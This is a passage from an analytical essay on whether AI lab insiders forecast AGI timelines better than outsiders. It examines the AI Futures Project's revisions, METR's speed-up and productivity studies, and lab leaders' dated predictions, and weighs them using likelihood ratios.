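OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months before its launch in September 2024. If o1 drove staff forecasts, staff should have begun predicting earlier dates for AGI around the end of 2023. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay is the closest thing to a record of what they expected. He predicted AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and cited insiders' confidence that the labs would get past the shortage of training text, which fits with news of o1 spreading inside the company. But half of OpenAI's staff had already predicted AGI by about 2035 in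 a vote reported in 2020, and nobody outside the company knows when their forecasts moved closer to 2027. Executives' statements can't fill this gap, since Mira Murati said in June 2024, while o1 was still secret, that OpenAI's internal models were not far ahead of the free ones.

The evidence on outsiders is clearer. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who has no lab job, scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. He says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected this by the end of 2025. So even an outsider who followed AI closely took more than a year after o1's release to fully accept the new trend, which is longer than OpenAI had kept o1 secret. He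 was delayed mostly by the difficulty of interpreting the evidence, and staff who saw o1 early may have had the same difficulty.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts had put it at 8.6%. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people at a frontier lab usually know what frontier models can do months before anyone else. But this result was so new that it surprised many researchers at OpenAI too.

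Brown's comment supports the idea that staff normally know about results before outsiders do, but it also shows that the rest of a company may not know what one team has achieved. Most of OpenAI's staff can't have shortened their timelines because of a result they hadn't heard about. Outsiders also had a good public clue, since Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal the year before. The result didn't lead to a general shift towards earlier dates. Within a month, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Ryan Greenblatt had lengthened his timeline.

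Mythos Preview should be an easier case, because Anthropic's staff used the model for about a month before the company published its test results in April 2026. On 2 April, before those results came out, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. It cited mostly public evidence, especially the rapid improvement of coding agents. In August, four months after the Mythos results were published, its forecasters wrote that their timelines had barely changed.

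Outsiders could see from Mythos that Anthropic had made one unusually good model, but they could not tell whether the pace of progress had changed. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, the model scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, equal to about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was back within the error bars of that trend. Staff may have known by then whether the pace had changed, but no dated forecasts from March 2026 show whether they changed their minds first.

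### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed record of forecasters changing their minds. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they gave more than half the probability to later years. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform human programmers was 2030.

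The forecasters moved their dates later over the rest of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had more data and put the figure at about 75%. Meanwhile they had begun to move their dates earlier again:

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
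|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | AI able to replace the best human researchers |

The November milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, so the last revision is larger than the dates suggest.

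In April the forecasters relied mainly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases its preferred method on how much AI speeds up a lab's programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

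Some of these inputs came from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported speed-up in coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo thought the employees were probably exaggerating, so he used lower figures. Still, a group of outsiders was already basing part of its forecast on what lab staff said about themselves.

The November update relied more on evidence from inside Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure,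 its median date for AI able to replace the best researchers became February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, the latest of which came from extending the trend in speed-ups that staff reported.

### Whether outsiders were catching up with insiders

At first sight, this fits the insider-knowledge explanation. Lab researchers had told the project that automated AI research was coming sooner than it expected, and in April it gave their views only some weight. In November, it saw a summary of some of their evidence and moved towards their views.

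A 2025 survey also suggests that strong evidence could bring groups with different views closer to agreement. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so that one result would close most of the gap. The two groups still disagreed strongly about whether faster progress would disrupt society, and both samples were tiny.

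Still, the November revisions are weaker support than they look, because the insiders weren't all ahead of the outsiders. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic said in a prospectus filed shortly before METR published its report that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra, an outsider who had only the public version of the report, concluded within days of seeing it that the company had already crossed that threshold.

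The people who changed their forecasts also knew one another, so their changes should not be counted as independent readings of METR's evidence. METR's office is in a shared workspace in Berkeley, one floor below the AI Futures Project, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Cotra's article appeared the day after METR's report, and she thanked Greenblatt for discussion and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Lifland and colleagues published their new dates four days later. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that by 19 November the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

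Not everyone who follows AI closely reached the same conclusion. Three weeks after METR's report, Patel (2026) introduced a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Mowshowitz put the chance that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

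The revisions show that detailed evidence from inside a lab can shift skilled outsiders' forecasts by a year or more, at least when an evaluator they trust vouches for it. It doesn't follow that lab staff moved first for the same reason. They were already giving early dates before Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, so the acceleration can't explain why they started.

### Why so many forecasters moved together

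The AI Futures Project wasn't alone in reversing direction. During 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Metaculus users and even Dario Amodei moved their dates for AGI later. Among well-known forecasters with a published record, only Todd seems to have moved his earlier. Then, between January and April 2026, everyone in that circle who changed their date moved it earlier. (Their definitions of AGI differ, and some people changed their own definition between forecasts.)

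Shared evidence could move lab staff's forecasts in the same direction, but it doesn't have to, because its effect depends on what each person expected. If AI can complete four-hour tasks at the end of a year, someone who had predicted eight hours should move their date for transformative AI later, and someone who had predicted two hours should move theirs earlier. Herding, where people follow one another, tends to move everyone in the same direction whatever they expected.

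By this standard, some of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 makes sense. Progress was slower than *AI 2027* had described, which was a reason to move that forecast later. It was also faster than Todd had expected, so he had reason to move his earlier. But Todd found that his benchmark forecasts, though too low, had been higher than most people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters were therefore about to see AI do better on such tests than they expected, yet many of them were moving their AGI forecasts later.

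People may have moved their forecasts later for a good reason. In July 2025 METR published a trial that seemed to show AI improving at tests but not at useful work. Or they may have been influenced by the disappointment that followed GPT-5. Both would have pushed forecasts later in the same months, so the timing doesn't show which one mattered. Amodei's revision fits poorly with the insider-knowledge explanation. If his forecasts depended on evidence outsiders lacked, we wouldn't necessarily expect them to move later at the same time as Metaculus's.

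The shared evidence was stronger in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that METR updated its test early in the year, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The post puts the new growth rate at tenfold a year (doubling about every three and a half months), compared with about 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate. It forecasts that this pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, but still suggests AGI in about three years.

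Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models. This gave almost anyone who had expected steady progress reason to move their dates earlier, so forecasters could all have moved the same way in early 2026 without copying each other.

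But forecasters who relied on METR's task lengths could still share an error, because the change of tasks altered an input they all used.

Reversals are another sign to look for. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because they would already have made it. Lifland's median went from 2030 to early 2032 and back to mid-2030 in about a year, although the milestone changed slightly. One reversal could easily be bad luck, but if people's dates regularly moved later after a disappointing launch and earlier again after a good one, that would show they were overreacting to the latest news, or to the way their friends talked about it.

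### Four forecasts and how they turned out

Four forecasts that name a date allow a rough comparison between the labs and outside experts. Three come from lab leaders or official lab documents, because ordinary staff rarely publish such forecasts.

| Forecast | Made | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | March 2025 | Wrong for code in general, roughly right for Anthropic |
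| Anthropic: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 | Undecided |
| OpenAI's goal: "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | October 2025 | No agreed test |
| Expert panel: by 2040, AI will probably (60%) have given substantial help with solving a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | Happened in September 2026 |

Amodei made the first forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations and added that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant. Seven months later, in October 2025, he said the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The forecast was far too early for the world as a whole. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.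 Other AI tools wrote code too, but not nearly enough to bring the total to 90%.

This is the kind of error we might expect from a well-placed insider. Amodei could see how fast programmers were taking up AI at a company full of enthusiasts with the newest models, and he seems to have assumed that everyone else was close behind. The share of code written by AI also isn't a good measure of progress. A study that Ars Technica reported in October 2026 found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code (cited in AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026).

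Anthropic made its forecast of powerful AI in a submission to the US government. It defined such systems partly by intellectual ability equal to that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI has now proved results in mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the forecast came true in that subject. It hasn't yet in most other disciplines, and METR's evidence of faster progress came mostly from tasks whose answers are easy to check. The forecast's deadline is a few months away. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, gave only a 35–65% chance that it would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. So Anthropic's forecast will probably prove too early, but perhaps by only a year or two.

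OpenAI's research intern was a goal, and Sam Altman wrote that the company might "totally fail" at it. He also wrote that OpenAI hoped to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He didn't specify what an intern would have to do. The labs had one by September 2026 if the definition is loose. Anthropic, for example, estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August. It's unclear whether the labs met a stricter definition, such as an intern that can choose and finish a worthwhile project alone. A lab can also put more people and computers behind a goal as the deadline approaches, so meeting a goal is weaker evidence of foresight than correctly predicting something the lab doesn't control.

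The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. It was right to think this more likely than not, but it expected a much longer wait. If the chance was the same each year, the panel's forecast implied about 6% a year and only about 7% by September 2026, when OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of this kind. Todd himself had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7%.

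Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has well-connected friends in AI but doesn't work at a frontier lab. He could have been repeating what they told him about internal results, or the general optimism he calls the San Francisco consensus. He would have made the same correct forecast either way.

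Across the forecasts Todd examined, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and those who were too optimistic were mostly lab leaders. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This rule covers an 18-month period in which AI sped up, and the dates for the leaders' boldest claims haven't arrived yet. But over that period, believing their forecasts with a delay was a better guide than the usual view that outsiders can ignore them as hype.

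### How well people judge their own experience

A lab employee's claim that AI has doubled their speed is hard to check, even though it isn't a forecast, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to test this. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed regularly to large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their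 screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even the lower end is far from the programmers' own estimate.

Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The machine-learning experts included both frontier lab staff and academics, so people from both sides of the timelines debate made the same mistake.

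The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, used by people who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that it didn't show AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help. The more lasting finding is that skilled people could be wrong about whether AI had helped them, even straight after doing the work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true speed-up was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay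 to $50 an hour, and some programmers now ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. METR concluded that AI was probably helping programmers more than in early 2025, but that the trial gave only weak evidence of how much.

In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, over a third of them academics and PhD students. Their median answer was that AI let them work three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building a colourful dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR's own staff, who knew about METR's earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could check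 the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

By then outsiders were using the 2025 trial to dismiss what lab staff reported. In a forum thread started by wunan, participants discussed a document in which heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median twofold speed-up. One participant rejected the figure because METR had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. It's reasonable to discount such reports, and the trial gives some idea of how much. The programmers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's users had made the same mistake, their real speed-up would have been about 1.3 times, which is still a gain. The error may well have changed as the tools improved.

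Another way to check staff's reports is to look at their output. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had made individual researchers there more than twice as productive. The twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff informally reported in October may also be consistent with METR's much lower estimate for the company's models, because an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for it to run.

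So an employee's sense that everything is speeding up is evidence, but the size of the speedup they feel is unreliable, and a forecast that extends it can be wrong by years. This also gives some support to the insular-culture explanation. Colleagues who all feel twelve times as fast will find it easy to agree that AI is about to take over their jobs, and none of them can compare last month's work with what they would have done without AI.

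### How much one correct forecast should count

If lab staff turn out to be right about AGI, that won't by itself show that they had private evidence. A community that always expects fast progress will look wise whenever progress is fast. People can also be right because they reason well from public evidence. *AI 2027*, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts of the period, was written outside the labs, although it drew partly on Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI.

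A likelihood ratio shows how far a result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Suppose an employee predicts that AI will pass a difficult test within a year. If staff have useful private evidence, such predictions might come true 60% of the time. If they are only repeating local opinion, the predictions might still come true 40% of the time, because AI has been improving quickly. If the prediction comes true, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should now give private evidence a probability of 60%. If the prediction fails, the ratio is 40/60, and that probability should fall from 50% to 40%.

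One real example is a 2022 bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, neither of whom worked at a frontier lab, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. AI succeeded, an outcome Yudkowsky had considered about twice as likely as Christiano had. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, but it doesn't settle much, as Christiano had pointed out when they made the bet.

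The likelihood ratios of several correct forecasts can be multiplied together only if the forecasts are separate tests. Five such forecasts with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to raise an even chance to 88%. But someone who correctly predicted five benchmark scores in 2026 may have made just one good judgement, that the faster trend since 2024 would continue, in which case they deserve credit for something closer to one success.

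A harder problem is that accurate predictions could come from private evidence or from good reasoning about public evidence. If staff would be right 60% of the time either way, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is one, and even a hundred correct predictions would favor neither. Telling them apart requires staff to predict something that the public evidence makes unlikely. If a prediction has a 60% chance of being correct given private evidence and a 5% chance without it, the ratio is 12, and a correct prediction would raise the probability that staff have private evidence from 50% to 92%.

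The nearest real case is Anthropic's speed-up. In August 2026 the company privately reported that AI had nearly doubled the pace of its research, while Lifland and colleagues' model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. If the private report is treated as giving such a speed-up at least a 50% chance, METR's later estimate favours the insiders by more than 12 to one. This is strong evidence that people at Anthropic knew more than outsiders about how fast their own company was moving that summer, but much weaker evidence that they know when AI will take over the research, because they were measuring a speed-up that had already happened and the timing of a takeover depends on whether it continues.
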